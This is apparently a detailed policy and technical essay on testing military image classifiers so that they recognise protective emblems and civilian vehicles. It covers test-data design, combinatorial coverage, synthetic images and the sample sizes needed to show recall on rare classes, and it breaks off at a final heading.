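Suppose farm trucks pass the camera 20,000 times a month and the system labels 1% of them as army trucks. Analysts correct nearly all of these errors in a minute or so, and testers give each error a harm score of 1. Ambulances pass only 40 times a month, but the system misreads half of them, and testers give each error a harm score of 100. The expected monthly harm is 200 for farm trucks and 2,000 for ambulances, although farm trucks are 500 times as common.

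An item can also be rare on the roads but common among the system's false alarms. Suppose 20,000 civilian vehicles pass in a month, and ten of them are armoured aid vehicles. The system wrongly flags eight of the ten aid vehicles and about 20 (0.1%) of the others. Aid vehicles then make up 0.05% of the traffic but 29% of the false alarms that reach the targeting cell. Frequency also changes with events, as the table shows for civil defence trucks, which crowd the roads just after shelling.

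These products shouldn't settle the order by themselves. Before a test, nobody knows the chance of a misreading, and the harm values are judgements that program staff short of time could quietly reduce. A simpler and safer rule is to list every item whose misreading could lead to an attack on people or places that the law protects, however rare the item is. Testers can then use the estimates to decide how much effort to give each item. Finding enough examples of rare items for a meaningful result is a separate difficulty.

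### How local knowledge gets onto the list

An engineer in another country is unlikely to think of irrigation pipes, but aid organisations, local medical services, farmers, former residents and soldiers who have served in the area might. Testers can show them unlabelled drone video and ask what is happening in it, then run the classifier on the same video and ask them to review its most confident answers. Cases where their answers differ from the classifier's are good candidates for the list.

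Military lawyers can also contribute. According to *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022), the developers of Athena AI, an Australian classifier, began with scenarios from a former military legal officer, which researchers, defence scientists and industry then reviewed.

The main source for locations and routes is humanitarian notification, in which aid organisations tell forces where they are and where they plan to travel. CNA describes the process as largely improvised, with duplicate entries, delays, formats that differ between theatres, and a lack of trust between the two sides. It recommended a secure shared database, the Human Security Information System, which could feed no-strike lists and help analysts interpret people's daily movements. CNA attributes the misidentification behind the 2015 US attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in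 Kunduz, Afghanistan, to analysis focused only on threats. The US aid agency USAID was leading work on the database, but the government closed the agency in 2025.

The Pentagon has also lost much of its own expertise. Its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from roughly 40 people to nine during 2025, according to the department's report to Congress, cited in *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026). The department's report also claims that the centre built a "civilian environment layer" for Maven and an AI assistant, and that these cut the time needed to validate civilian information by 97% in an Army exercise. No independent body has verified the claim, and the figure measures only speed, so it doesn't show whether the validated information was correct.

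### The proposal for pass/fail emblem tests

Just Security argues that the Pentagon has no specific requirement for targeting algorithms to recognise humanitarian workers, and no clear standard for measuring whether they do. It proposes that the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and CDAO make emblem recognition mandatory in test policy. DOT&E would add pass/fail tests of whether a targeting algorithm refrains from recommending a strike when a protective emblem is present. Before deployment, the combatant commander, the officer in charge of US forces in a region, would have to certify that the system had been validated for local aid organisations and civilian conditions. The ICRC, possibly with the UN's humanitarian office, would set up a working group on training data and standards.

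The legal argument rests on the duty to take feasible precautions to protect civilians, which is set out in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I and in a matching rule of customary law. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, so for US forces the argument depends on the customary rule.

A pass/fail test needs more detail than the article gives. A system that never recommended a strike would pass, so testers also have to include lawful targets without emblems and check that the system still finds them. They need a rule for images that show an emblem on a different object, such as a clinic across the street from a rocket launcher. They also have to decide which component to test, because even if a classifier recognises every emblem, a language model that ranks its findings can still put an ambulance near the top. An emblem test added to the Pentagon's manual, which excludes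 generative AI, would leave the ranking untested.

Regional sign-off has a better basis in the evidence, because accuracy fell sharply in new places in the *WILDS* and radar experiments. Shoker and Dorsey also call for testing specific to the context of use. In practice, though, a commander in a hurry could sign the form without any local test results, and most of the staff who might have supplied them are gone. A signature would mean more if the form had to include the list of items and the result for each.

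### Whether emblems are missing from training data

Just Security writes that emblems "appear to be absent from training sets or treated as background noise" in military models. This is its least certain claim. Militaries rarely publish their training data, so the claim is an inference.

Some evidence supports it. *Case Study* (Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan, 2022) examines AIM, a research system that Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States built so that one operator could control many uncrewed vehicles. AIM could not recognise protected symbols, so a person watching the video had to do it. But AIM was an experimental control system, so its limits are weak evidence about the data behind a targeting classifier. CNA's 2023 paper lists emblem recognition among the ways AI could help civilians, which suggests that CNA did not regard it as standard.

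Roberson and colleagues describe Athena AI as an object classifier that identifies protected symbols, signs of surrender, non-combatants and signs of injury, and warns the operator that an object or person cannot be targeted. The researcher Christine Boshuijzen-van Burken told Riotact (2023), a Canberra news site, that military vision systems include the red cross and red crescent. In a company sheet, Athena AI (2023) lists Australian Army headquarters and combat engineers among its customers.

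So the claim is false for military AI in general and unproven for American systems. Athena's existence doesn't show that the problem is solved. Its chief executive co-wrote the paper, which gives no accuracy figures for emblems. A program needs the test even if its training data includes emblems, and will probably fail it if the data doesn't.

Recognizing a symbol helps only if someone acts on it. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), participants in simulated battlefield scenarios chose whether to shoot, with or without labels from Athena. The labels made no significant difference to their choices, but the scenes were fairly simple and participants trusted their own eyes. An emblem alert is most useful when the operator has not noticed an ambulance, so the result is a reason to test alerts in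 harder scenes rather than drop them.

### Misused emblems, infrared and unmarked hospitals

Some fighters will paint red crosses on their trucks once they learn that software spares vehicles marked this way. The Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025) explains that the ban on misusing protective emblems is absolute and applies even if nobody is deceived. Just Security argues that an enemy's crime does not remove the duty to protect civilians.

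That answers the legal question, but designers must still decide how the system should respond to an emblem. If an emblem always blocked an attack, enemy forces would soon put emblems on their launchers. But if the software could overrule an emblem by itself, a classification error could kill patients. The system should therefore withhold its nomination and refer the case to a person, who can look for signs that the emblem is being abused and consider whether the law requires a warning before an attack. The delay matters little for a building that analysts have watched for days, but it could lead to deaths when a launcher is about to fire, so testers should measure how long the referral takes.

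Infrared is a harder problem because the emblem may not appear in the image. Red and white paint on the same door are usually at nearly the same temperature. CNA warns that operators are now more likely to miss coloured symbols because modern battlefield sensors are attuned to infrared. It suggests automatic emblem recognition as a safeguard, but this also needs a colour image. Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2024), in *A next-generation protective emblem*, give the example of two British armoured vehicles of the same type, one for engineers and one for medics, distinguished only by small painted emblems.

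The treaty rules allow emblems that infrared devices can detect. Where local medical services use such emblems, testers should include them. Elsewhere, testing the classifier on infrared images of painted emblems will only confirm that it cannot detect them. Testers should instead check whether the system requires a colour view or another source before it nominates a vehicle at night.

Training on emblems can also teach a model to treat a missing emblem as evidence that a vehicle is military. Suppose a training set has 100 ambulances with emblems, 855 unmarked army trucks and 45 unmarked civilian trucks. Because 95% of the unmarked vehicles are military, the model can do well in training by relying on this shortcut. In a town where most unmarked vehicles belong to civilians, it could misclassify many of them as military. Hinck and colleagues note that most people whom the law protects carry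 no emblem.

Testers can check whether a model treats a missing emblem as a sign of hostility by comparing images of the same hospital or vehicle with the emblem visible, covered by a tarpaulin or snow, and removed. Removing the emblem may reasonably lower the score for "medical". If it also raises the score for "military", the model has learned the wrong association, and training it on more pictures of red crosses could make that worse. The training and test data must also include unmarked clinics, ambulances and aid trucks.

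### Emblems that machines could read

Since painted emblems are hard for sensors to detect, some researchers want to add signals. Hinck and colleagues, from the German armed forces' university and staff college, propose that a hospital constantly transmit its position and a secure code by radar. An approaching weapon would compare the position with its own, check a database to confirm that a protected site is registered there, and then send a short-range radio request. If a tag at the hospital replied, the weapon would break off the attack. They also suggest laying out field hospitals in a cross shape, so that missiles that navigate by comparing the terrain with a stored map could recognise them.

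The obstacles are large. States would have to agree on the system and fit receivers to their weapons, or retire any weapons they could not convert. Jamming could block the signal, and weapons might be unable to reach the database. An ambulance has no fixed position to register. Digital certificates could expose fakes, but a common type takes up 1 to 2 kilobytes, and a passive radio tag holds about 1 kilobyte. Hinck and colleagues also admit that cheating would become more attractive because a false signal could stop an attack automatically. Even a pause for human review, they acknowledge, would give the defenders time to destroy the weapon.

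The ICRC's own digital emblem instead marks the computers and networks of medical services and certain humanitarian operations as protected from cyber operations, and a NATO cyber defence centre has tested it in an exercise, according to the Lieber Institute. It would not help a drone recognise an ambulance. D'Cunha says states could bring the emblem into law by amending an annex to Additional Protocol I or by adopting a new protocol, as they did for the red crystal in 2005.

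According to Just Security, the technical hurdles to a next-generation emblem are too high for now, and the existing emblems should be tested first. If states do adopt a machine-readable emblem, testers will also have to cover forged, jammed and missing signals. A village clinic without a transmitter would have the same legal protection as before, and a weapon that treated a missing signal as permission to attack would repeat the mistake of treating unmarked hospitals as unprotected.

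## Building test data and measuring what it covers

To turn a list of symbols and regional cues into a test, testers need images of each item, correct labels, and a record of where the images came from. They also need to know which images the developers have already used. The Department of Defense's manual therefore divides a program's data into four datasets.

| Dataset | Purpose | Where the data come from | Who may see it |
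|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Teach the model | Real data, synthetic data or both | Developers and testers |
| Validation | Check learning and adjust the model's settings | Same population as the training data | Developers and testers |
| Test | Measure the finished model | May be the same population again | Developers and testers |
| Independent test | Measure performance in the conditions of use | Existing military scenarios, including conditions unlike the training data | Testers only |

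The independent test set must not share any instances with the other three sets. The program manager appoints a "trusted agent", a role the manual does not define, to help build and maintain the test data. The operational test agency and this agent choose the images and withhold them from the developers.

The manual also calls for the independent set to grow over time. This is sensible because a hidden dataset becomes less useful each time testers use it. If testers tell the developers after every round which classes failed, the developers can tune the model to images they have never seen, and the score may rise without any improvement in the field.

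### Why data from the training population cannot reveal regional failure

The Department of Defense's guidebook describes setting aside 10 to 30% of the training pool as a common way to get test data. Testers may then divide that portion into a test set for the developers and independent sets for outside testers. The guidebook advises them to check that the parts are statistically similar.

Testing a model on images held out at random from the collected pool catches a model that has memorised its training images, since it will do badly on the held-out ones. The test can't reveal a failure in a district where nobody collected images. Suppose a program has 50,000 images from two districts and sets aside 10,000 at random for testing. Performance in a third district doesn't count towards the measured error rate, and a pool ten times larger from the same two districts would only give more precise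 error rates for those two.

The manual requires the independent test set to represent operations and include examples from outside the training conditions. A program that only divides its data pool into training and test sets may have a test set that is independent in name but has the same gaps as the training data.

### Collection and labelling

Testers should collect images with the sensor the mission will use, at the altitude the unit will fly, and on several flights for each important condition. If every picture of an ambulance in the rain comes from one afternoon, a good result may depend on that afternoon's light or on one clean vehicle. Where possible, somebody on the ground should record what each object was, because an analyst looking at a blurred image may have to guess.

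People who know the region should help label the test data. If two foreign analysts both mistake irrigation pipes for rocket tubes, their labels will agree, and a classifier that makes the same mistake will score better than one that doesn't. Labellers should work separately, without seeing the classifier's answer, and be free to write "cannot tell". They can also use information that the classifier lacks, such as the previous ten minutes of video.

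Overall agreement between labellers is a poor measure of their agreement on rare classes. Suppose two people label 1,000 images. Both mark the same eight as ambulances, the first marks four more, and the second marks a different six. They agree on 99% of all images, but on only eight of the 18 that either of them called an ambulance. Someone with local knowledge should decide the labels for the other ten before anyone uses those images to score a model.

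### Near-duplicates and data leakage

Data leakage occurs when information about the test images reaches the model during training. This happens easily with video, where a camera that records 30 frames a second and follows a truck for 20 seconds produces 600 nearly identical images. If a program randomly assigns 80% of the frames to training and 20% to the test, a test frame from the middle of the sequence has a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) of having at least one of its two neighbours in the training data. The model can then classify the test frame correctly by memorizing that neighbour.

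The manual's ban on shared instances does not clearly prevent this, since two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart are different images. Testers need to search for near-duplicates as well as exact copies. Software can reduce each image to a short list of numbers and flag pairs with similar lists, which can catch cropped or brightened copies. A person has to check the similarity cut-off, because a loose one will flag two different trucks on the same road as duplicates and a strict one will miss copies.

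Even after this search, frames taken ten seconds apart may look different but still show the same truck on the same ground. Testers can avoid this problem by keeping all frames from the same flight or place on one side of the split.

| What stays together | What test images can share with training images | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Each image | The same vehicle, ground, weather and flight | Performance on more frames from the same flights |
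| Each flight | The same roads and buildings | Performance on another flight in a familiar area |
| Each place | The sensor and the types of object | Performance in an unfamiliar area |

The choice of test data can decide the result. In Shaya's radar experiment, a network did well on held-out images from its training scenes but misclassified most images from new scenes.

However, testing a model in one unfamiliar place is not enough to show that it will work in others. *An Open and Transferable Deep Learning Framework for Mapping Urban Tree Canopy* describes a model that was trained only on Los Angeles and showed promising results in San Francisco and Phoenix, as judged by eye. *Identifying the vegetation type in Google Earth images using a convolutional neural network*, a study of Japanese bamboo forests, found that models generally transferred poorly between sites, and that the distance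 between two sites did not predict how well a model would transfer. Success in a neighbouring district is therefore weak evidence that a model will work in the next one, so testers should hold out several districts that differ in terrain and building style.

### Data cards

A team can split images by flight only if it has the flight numbers. The manual requires the test strategy to include data cards, which describe a dataset's sources, how people collected and labelled it, its intended use, and decisions that affect the model's performance. For drone images, the underlying records should include at least the flight, date, place, sensor, altitude, viewing angle, light, weather, labellers and any later changes to the image.

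Preparing data can remove the cases that testers most need. The guidebook lists eliminating numerical outliers as a normal step in cleaning data. A similar filter for images could delete the only ambulances in the dataset because an unusual roof marking makes them outliers. Testers who know about the filter can ask to see what it removed.

A data card should also state what the dataset lacks. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Lanus, Lee and Freeman, 2024) proposes adding a measure of coverage and a list of gaps. Organisations could then exchange this summary even when the images are too sensitive to share.

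### Combinatorial coverage

Coverage is the share of the relevant conditions, or combinations of conditions, that a test includes. Combinatorial coverage makes this exact. Testers choose some factors, such as light and weather, and divide each into a few values. A t-way combination is one value for each of t different factors, so "red crescent at dusk" is a two-way combination, or pair. The measure is:

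t-way coverage = number of t-way combinations in the data ÷ number of valid t-way combinations

Impossible combinations do not count. In this invented example for a colour camera, all of them are possible.

| Factor | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Marking | None, red cross, red crescent, UN lettering | 4 |
| Light | Daylight, dusk | 2 |
| Marked object | Vehicle, building, tent | 3 |
| Weather | Clear, haze, rain, snow | 4 |
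| Viewing angle | Overhead, steep, slanted | 3 |
| District | A, B, C, D, E | 5 |

The factors have 4 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 1,440 full combinations. Multiplying the numbers of values for every two factors and adding the products gives the number of pairs. Marking contributes 4 × (2 + 3 + 4 + 3 + 5) = 68, and the next four factors add 30, 36, 32 and 15, for a total of 181.

Each image shows one value of each factor, so it covers 15 pairs. Covering every pair takes at least 20 images, because there are 20 pairs of marking and district and each image can show only one of them. With careful selection, 20 images are enough here, far fewer than the 1,440 needed to test every combination. The approach comes from software testing, where interactions between a few components cause nearly all failures. It is less certain that this also holds for learned models.

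Suppose a test set has 50,000 images, including 600 of red crescents. Every crescent is on a vehicle in daylight, so the set has no images that pair a crescent with another kind of object or with other lighting. It contains all other pairs of attributes.

| Red crescent combined with | Possible pairs | Pairs present | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 2 | 1 | Dusk |
| Marked object | 3 | 1 | Building, tent |
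| Weather | 4 | 4 | None |
| Viewing angle | 3 | 3 | None |
| District | 5 | 5 | None |
| Total | 17 | 14 | 3 |

The set covers 178 of 181 pairs, or 98.3%, but it has no images of a hospital or medical tent with a red crescent, and none of a red crescent at dusk. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* notes that coverage can show where even large volumes of data are inadequate. Here, testers would find the gaps only by reading the list of missing pairs, because the total looks excellent. If all 600 crescent images came from one flight, in clear weather over one district and at one angle, 12 of the 17 crescent pairs would be missing and total coverage would still be 93.4%.

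Counting larger combinations reveals more of what is missing. Even if the original set contained every combination that its crescent images allow, it would still lack 41 of the 819 three-way combinations and 300 of the 1,440 full combinations. Testers could require three-way coverage for protective emblems and accept pairwise coverage elsewhere. They should also repeat the count after splitting the data by flight or place, since the split may have put every snow image on one side.

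### Comparing the test data with the training data

A test set can cover every pair and still leave open which pairs are new to the model. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), from Virginia Tech and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defined a measure for comparing two datasets:

share of new combinations = combinations in the test data but not in the training data ÷ all combinations in the test data

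The share of combinations in the test set that are missing from the training data ranges from zero, when none are missing, to one, when all are. Suppose testers add images until their set covers all 181 pairs, while the training data show crescents only on vehicles, in daylight and in two districts. Six pairs are then missing from the training data: crescents at dusk, on buildings, on tents and in each of the three other districts. The share is only 3.3%, but all six pairs involve the same protective emblem.

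The 2021 work compared images of aircraft from northern and southern California. A model trained on the southern images did worse in the north, while one trained on the northern images showed no such drop in the south. Lanus and colleagues report that the northern images contained 98% of the combinations of factor values in the southern ones, whereas the southern images contained only 88% of those in the northern ones. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) summarizes the finding as greater coverage leading to a better model. The evidence for that conclusion is limited, since it comes from one pair of regions, which may also have differed in ways the factors did not record.

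Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) describe a more controlled experiment in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*. They trained a network on 9,000 upright images of handwritten digits and tested it on 10,000 images at each of several rotations. They described every image by four factors: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how much ink it has, and its region on a map that places similar images close together. They called an image covered if all six pairs of its factor values appeared in the upright images.

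| Rotation | Accuracy, all images | Upright pairs absent from rotated images | Rotated pairs absent from upright images | Accuracy, covered images | Accuracy, uncovered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 4% | 7% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 6% | 5% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 44% | 9% | 10% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 27% | 15% | 7% | 31% | 10% |
| 90° | 17% | 28% | 9% | 21% | 9% |

Uncovered images were harder to classify at every angle, so coverage can help testers find difficult cases. But testers can't assume that the network will classify covered images correctly, since it misclassified about four in five of them at 90°.

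In the two columns on absent pairs, only the share of upright pairs absent from the rotated images rose steadily as accuracy fell. The share of rotated pairs new to the network, which a tester would naturally look at, was 7% at both 15° and 60°, while accuracy fell from 95% to 27%. Cody and colleagues also found no correlation between coverage and error until they added the map of similar images, because rotation barely changes the loops or the ink. The measure depends on choosing factors that reflect the change. In a military test, a list of factors that omits building style could give a reassuring figure for a town unlike any in the training data.

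They also compared a network trained only at 15° with one trained at 0°, 15° and 30°, testing both on 30,000 images at 30°, 45° and 60°. Broader training reduced the number of uncovered images from 1,337 to 232 and raised accuracy on covered images from 75% to 85%. Coverage may not explain all of the improvement, because the second network also had 12,000 training images instead of 9,000, and its training data already included one of the test angles, 30°.

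Evidence on using coverage to choose extra training images is mixed. Further training on uncovered digits alone did not improve accuracy at steep rotations, and mixing them into a random sample lowered it. Lanus and colleagues cite another experiment in which a few images chosen by coverage helped more than the same number chosen at random. Difficult images are useful in a test whether or not training on them improves accuracy.

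Lanus and colleagues also used In-Q-Tel's *RarePlanes*, a public set of 253 satellite scenes with 14,700 hand-labelled aircraft. They trained models with and without images from particular conditions, then checked whether leaving a condition out affected results on it. The evidence of an effect on the F1 score was strong for the type of natural environment (p = 0.0002) and the hour of day (p = 0.0012), and weaker for image resolution (p = 0.02). Season (p = 0.06) and the satellite's viewing angle (p = 0.37) were above the usual 0.05 threshold. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the condition had no effect, and it doesn't measure the size of the effect. Angle mattered greatly in Shaya's radar tests, so a program should run this kind of experiment with its own sensor before it drops a factor.

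The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024) presents DOT&E-sponsored research on these methods. The manual, which followed three months later, requires test agencies to define criteria for an adequate test. It offers two examples, without setting a minimum for either: how similar the test data are to the training data, and how the interactions between features in a dataset compare with those in the operational environment.

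### What a covered pair does not show

In the crescent example, two more images would cover the three missing pairs. A red crescent on a clinic at dusk would cover two, and one on a tent would cover the third. Coverage would then be 100% even if the classifier misread both images, because coverage measures only which pairs were tested. Estimating the success rate requires results from many separate examples. A hundred frames of the same clinic would not provide those, because the classifier is likely to make similar errors on all of them.

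In ordinary software, a combination of inputs that triggers a fault often does so every time, so one trial may be enough to find it. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that learned models differ because how often a combination appears in training influences what the model learns. One image of a crescent at dusk among 50,000 training images would make the pair "covered" but might have no effect on the model.

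They therefore developed measures of how often each combination appears and tried them on a public dataset with several older types of model. Uneven frequencies sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it. Standard methods for ranking feature importance did not predict which would happen, and adding data did not always remove the effect. Although this was a pilot study, testers have reason to report the number of images and the error rate for each important pair alongside the coverage figure.

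### Synthetic images of rare symbols

Some combinations of object and conditions are hard to photograph. A program may never find a medical tent with a red crescent in snow, and it can't send a crew to film ambulances under shellfire. According to the manual, simulation should help with infrequent and dangerous conditions, and the independent test set may include synthetic images. The guidebook defines synthetic data to include altered photographs, blends of several real examples and simulation output.

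Synthetic images are most useful when designers know what the object looks like and how the sensor would record it. A computer can render a known type of truck with a red crescent from any angle and in any light. It can also produce the matched scenes, differing only in the emblem, that testers need to check how a classifier treats a missing emblem. Such matches are hard to get from photographs of different trucks.

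These advantages depend on realism. Designers tend to draw a clean, bright crescent in the middle of the roof, while a real one may be faded, hand-painted or half covered in dust. A simulator may make a painted emblem stand out in infrared when a real sensor would not show it. Designers can only draw what they have thought of, so synthetic data will not reveal a local habit missing from the list.

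In training, synthetic images can also create a new shortcut. If every crescent is synthetic and every other vehicle is real, the model can learn to detect the simulator's smooth edges. It will then score perfectly on synthetic crescents and fail on real ones. Developers can reduce this risk by simulating unmarked vehicles too. Training on too many crescents may also make the model report crescents that aren't there. The guidebook calls this error "giraffing", after models that report nonexistent giraffes because their training pictures contained so many of them. *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Jordan and Sparrow, 2025), a presentation of the guidebook, describes synthetic data as both a solution and a possible problem.

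The guidebook suggests comparing synthetic and real images with principal components analysis, which finds the directions in which a dataset varies most. Very different results for the two sets point to a flaw in the simulation. Similar results are weaker evidence that the simulation is sound, because a classifier may rely on a small detail that contributes little to the overall variation. The guidebook also recommends checking which features influence the classifier's answers on each kind of image, and whether its performance differs between the two.

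A more direct check is to photograph some real ambulances, recreate each photograph in the simulator, and run the classifier on both. Testers should look at whether it makes the same mistakes in each pair, since it could have the same average accuracy on real and simulated images but get different ones wrong. An altered photograph must also stay in the same set as its original, whether training or test, or the classifier will be tested on images nearly identical to ones it trained on.

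Published results on aircraft give some support to using synthetic data in training. *RarePlanes* includes 50,000 synthetic satellite images with about 630,000 labelled aircraft, roughly 43 times as many as in its real images. IQT's *Synthesizing Robustness YOLTv4 Results Part 2 Dataset Size Requirements and Geographic Insights* reports that adding synthetic images, adapted to look more like real ones, helped more with rare aircraft than with common ones. But this conclusion rests on lines fitted to the scores for each aircraft type, which explained only 8% of the variation without the synthetic images and 11% with them, and some aircraft were far from the trend. The benefit also may not carry over to red crescents, because a red crescent is a small marking on a vehicle, whereas an aircraft type has a distinctive outline.

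Test reports should therefore give separate results for real and synthetic images. If a classifier recognises 181 of 190 synthetic crescents and four of ten real ones, its combined score is 92.5%, although it missed most of the real emblems. Reports should also give separate coverage figures for real and synthetic images. Two synthetic images could raise coverage in the crescent example from 98.3% to 100%, while the real data would still contain no red crescent on a building, on a tent or at dusk.

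## How many examples of a rare class a test needs

Suppose 20 of the 10,000 images in a test show a vehicle with a red crescent, and the classifier misses all 20 but gets every other image right. Its accuracy is 99.8%, so it would easily meet a requirement of 99%. These numbers are illustrative, as are any below without a named source.

*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports a similar problem in medicine, found by searching a medical-imaging classifier's results for weak subgroups. Among men with a high body mass index, accuracy was 89%, but recall (sensitivity) was 10%, plus or minus 10 points.

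Listing recall by class exposes such a failure, but the result for a rare class rests on little data. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) explains that the sample size for recall is the number of true examples of the class, so the test above has a sample of 20 images for crescents, not 10,000. The paper calculates that testers need 99 true examples to estimate a recall of about 90% to within 5 percentage points at 90% confidence, and 170 if recall is closer to 80%.

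### The zero-failure rule

If a classifier recognises a share R of all crescents, and each image is an independent trial, the chance that it gets n images right in a row is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. A classifier with a recall below R has an even smaller chance. Testers who want 95% confidence therefore choose n so that

Rⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln R

A perfect score on that many images supports a recall of at least R, because a classifier with lower recall would achieve it at most one time in twenty. The 95% means that such a classifier would fail the test at least 95% of the time, not that there is a 95% chance that recall is above R.

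The same reasoning works if testers allow a few misses, but the test has to be larger.

| Recall to be shown, 95% confidence | Images, no misses | Images, one miss allowed | Images, two misses allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

If the classifier in the first example had recognised all 20 crescents, the result would still have supported only a claim that recall was at least 86%. When a classifier misses none of n images, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 3/n. The classic article on the subject is Hanley and Lippman-Hand's "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" (1983), which *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) cites.

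The number of examples needed depends on the chosen confidence level. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a method for counting records in large collections, sets its upper limit at the rate where a sample would still have a 10% chance of containing no matching records. By that rule, 45 images with no misses would be enough to show at least 95% recall. *KinyaMed* (2026), a paper on requirements for a text dataset, allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side, which would raise the number to 72. A report that gives a minimum recall without its confidence level is therefore hard to compare with any other.

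### Bad systems that pass and good systems that fail

A test can pass a system that is too weak or fail one that is good enough. This table gives the chance of passing each of four possible tests.

| True recall | 10 images, no misses | 59 images, no misses | 93 images, up to one miss | 124 images, up to two misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 95% | 60% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
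| 97% | 74% | 17% | 23% | 28% |
| 99% | 90% | 55% | 76% | 87% |

A system that misses one crescent in five has an 11% chance of passing the 10-image test and almost no chance of passing the 59-image test. But a system with 97% recall, which is better than the requirement, passes the 59-image test only 17% of the time. Allowing misses in a larger test gives good systems a better chance without making it easier for weak ones to pass. Even with 124 images, though, a system with 97% recall will usually fail.

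The number of images needed rises steeply when a system is only slightly better than the requirement. *KinyaMed* calculates that a system with a true recall of 95% needs 365 cases to have at least an 80% chance of showing that its recall is above 91%. Program managers who expect 97% and require 95% need several hundred images of each symbol. With fewer, the system will probably fail the test.

Developers whose model fails will want to test it again. If officials allow five attempts with fresh images and accept the first clean result, a model with exactly 95% recall has a 22% chance of passing, instead of 5%. Developers may retrain the model between attempts, but retraining does not always improve it. Testers should therefore decide before the first attempt how many to allow, and report all of them.

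### When 300 images count as 19

The zero-failure rule assumes independent trials, but a classifier tends to make the same errors on all the images from one flight. A standard correction for this is

effective number of images = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of images, m is the number from each flight, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results within a flight. When ρ is 0, two images from the same flight are no more likely to share a result than two from different flights. When ρ is 1, all the images from a flight succeed or fail together.

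Suppose testers have 300 crescent images, 30 from each of ten flights, and ρ is 0.5. The divisor is 1 + 29 × 0.5, or 15.5, so the images count as about 19 independent ones. If the classifier misses none of them, the miss rate could still be as high as about 14%. Testers who treated all 300 images as independent would report an upper limit of 1%.

Extra images from the same ten flights barely help. With 1,000 images from each flight, the effective number is only about 20. Five images from each of 36 flights would total only 180, but their effective number would be 60. The flights also need to show different ambulances in different places.

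The value of ρ is hard to know. A test without misses can't show whether misses cluster, so testers have to take the value from earlier tests or assume the worst. In the worst case, each flight counts as one trial, and ten clean flights support a recall of only 74%. The formula is also an approximation, since statisticians derived it for averages rather than for perfect scores. *KinyaMed* describes the same problem in text. Its test rows come from a small stock of seed phrases, so the effective sample is closer to the number of phrases than to the number of rows.

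### Eight symbols in five regions

A mission's list of symbols might include eight markings that a unit could meet in five regions. Showing 95% recall for each marking in each region would take 8 × 5 × 59 = 2,360 independent encounters. At ten encounters a day, that is 236 days of flying. Testing each combination in daylight and at dusk would double the number of encounters, and requiring 99% recall would raise the original 2,360 to 11,960. According to the Department of Defense's guidebook, comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components.

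Even a large dataset may contain too few examples of a rare class. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) used records of more than 250,000 hospital admissions to find groups of patients for whom two models disagreed. Only the broad group of cardiac patients had enough observations for a statistically distinguishable result. The estimate for a smaller group, defined by age as well as cardiac diagnosis, was high but too uncertain to act on.

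If a system must score perfectly on all 40 combinations, it has only a 9% chance of passing even if its recall is 99.9% in each. If officials instead approve each combination that passes, and the true recall is 95% in all of them, about two will pass by luck. To keep the chance of any such lucky pass below 5%, testers would need 131 images for each combination, or 5,240 in all. Comparing many subgroups can also make some look weak by chance, and *meval* (2025), a toolbox for analysing medical-imaging models, stresses that analysts have to allow for this.

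American policy leaves the number of trials to each program. The Department of Defense's test-planning manual, *DoD Manual 5000.100* (2024), requires the test strategy to describe the sample size and, where appropriate, the statistical power (the chance that a test will detect a real effect) and confidence. The department's manual on AI testing calls for the independent test set to cover the relevant operational conditions "with statistical significance" but gives no number.

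DOT&E's *Best Practices for Assessing the Statistical Adequacy of Experimental Designs* (2013) warns against choosing a test's size from a single pass/fail calculation on overall performance. Such a calculation can't distinguish a good design from a bad one, because it doesn't account for where the trials take place. Fifty-nine ambulances on one sunny road would satisfy the zero-failure rule, but the test wouldn't measure performance in snow. The memo makes an exception for requirements that a system must be shown to meet. For these, it asks testers to show the chance of passing for several test sizes, much as the table above does. A minimum recall for protective emblems seems to fit that exception, but DOT&E's main concern, measuring how performance changes between conditions, applies to emblems too.

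Testers usually address this with a designed experiment, in which they vary several conditions together and fit a statistical model to all the results. A model with a separate effect for each symbol and each region needs 12 parameters for the 40 combinations: one baseline, seven differences between symbols and four between regions. Each trial then provides information about many combinations. This works if a region that makes one symbol harder to recognise makes the others harder to a similar degree. If the classifier fails only on red crescents in region C, the model will spread that failure across the other symbols and regions.

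The memo generally favours models that also include interactions between two conditions. But when the only conditions are symbol and region, adding every interaction brings the number of parameters back to 40 and removes most of the saving. Combinatorial test sets, such as the 20 images that can cover every pair of conditions, have low power to detect differences, so DOT&E considers them mostly unsuitable for measuring performance.

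### Why most alerts about a rare object can be false

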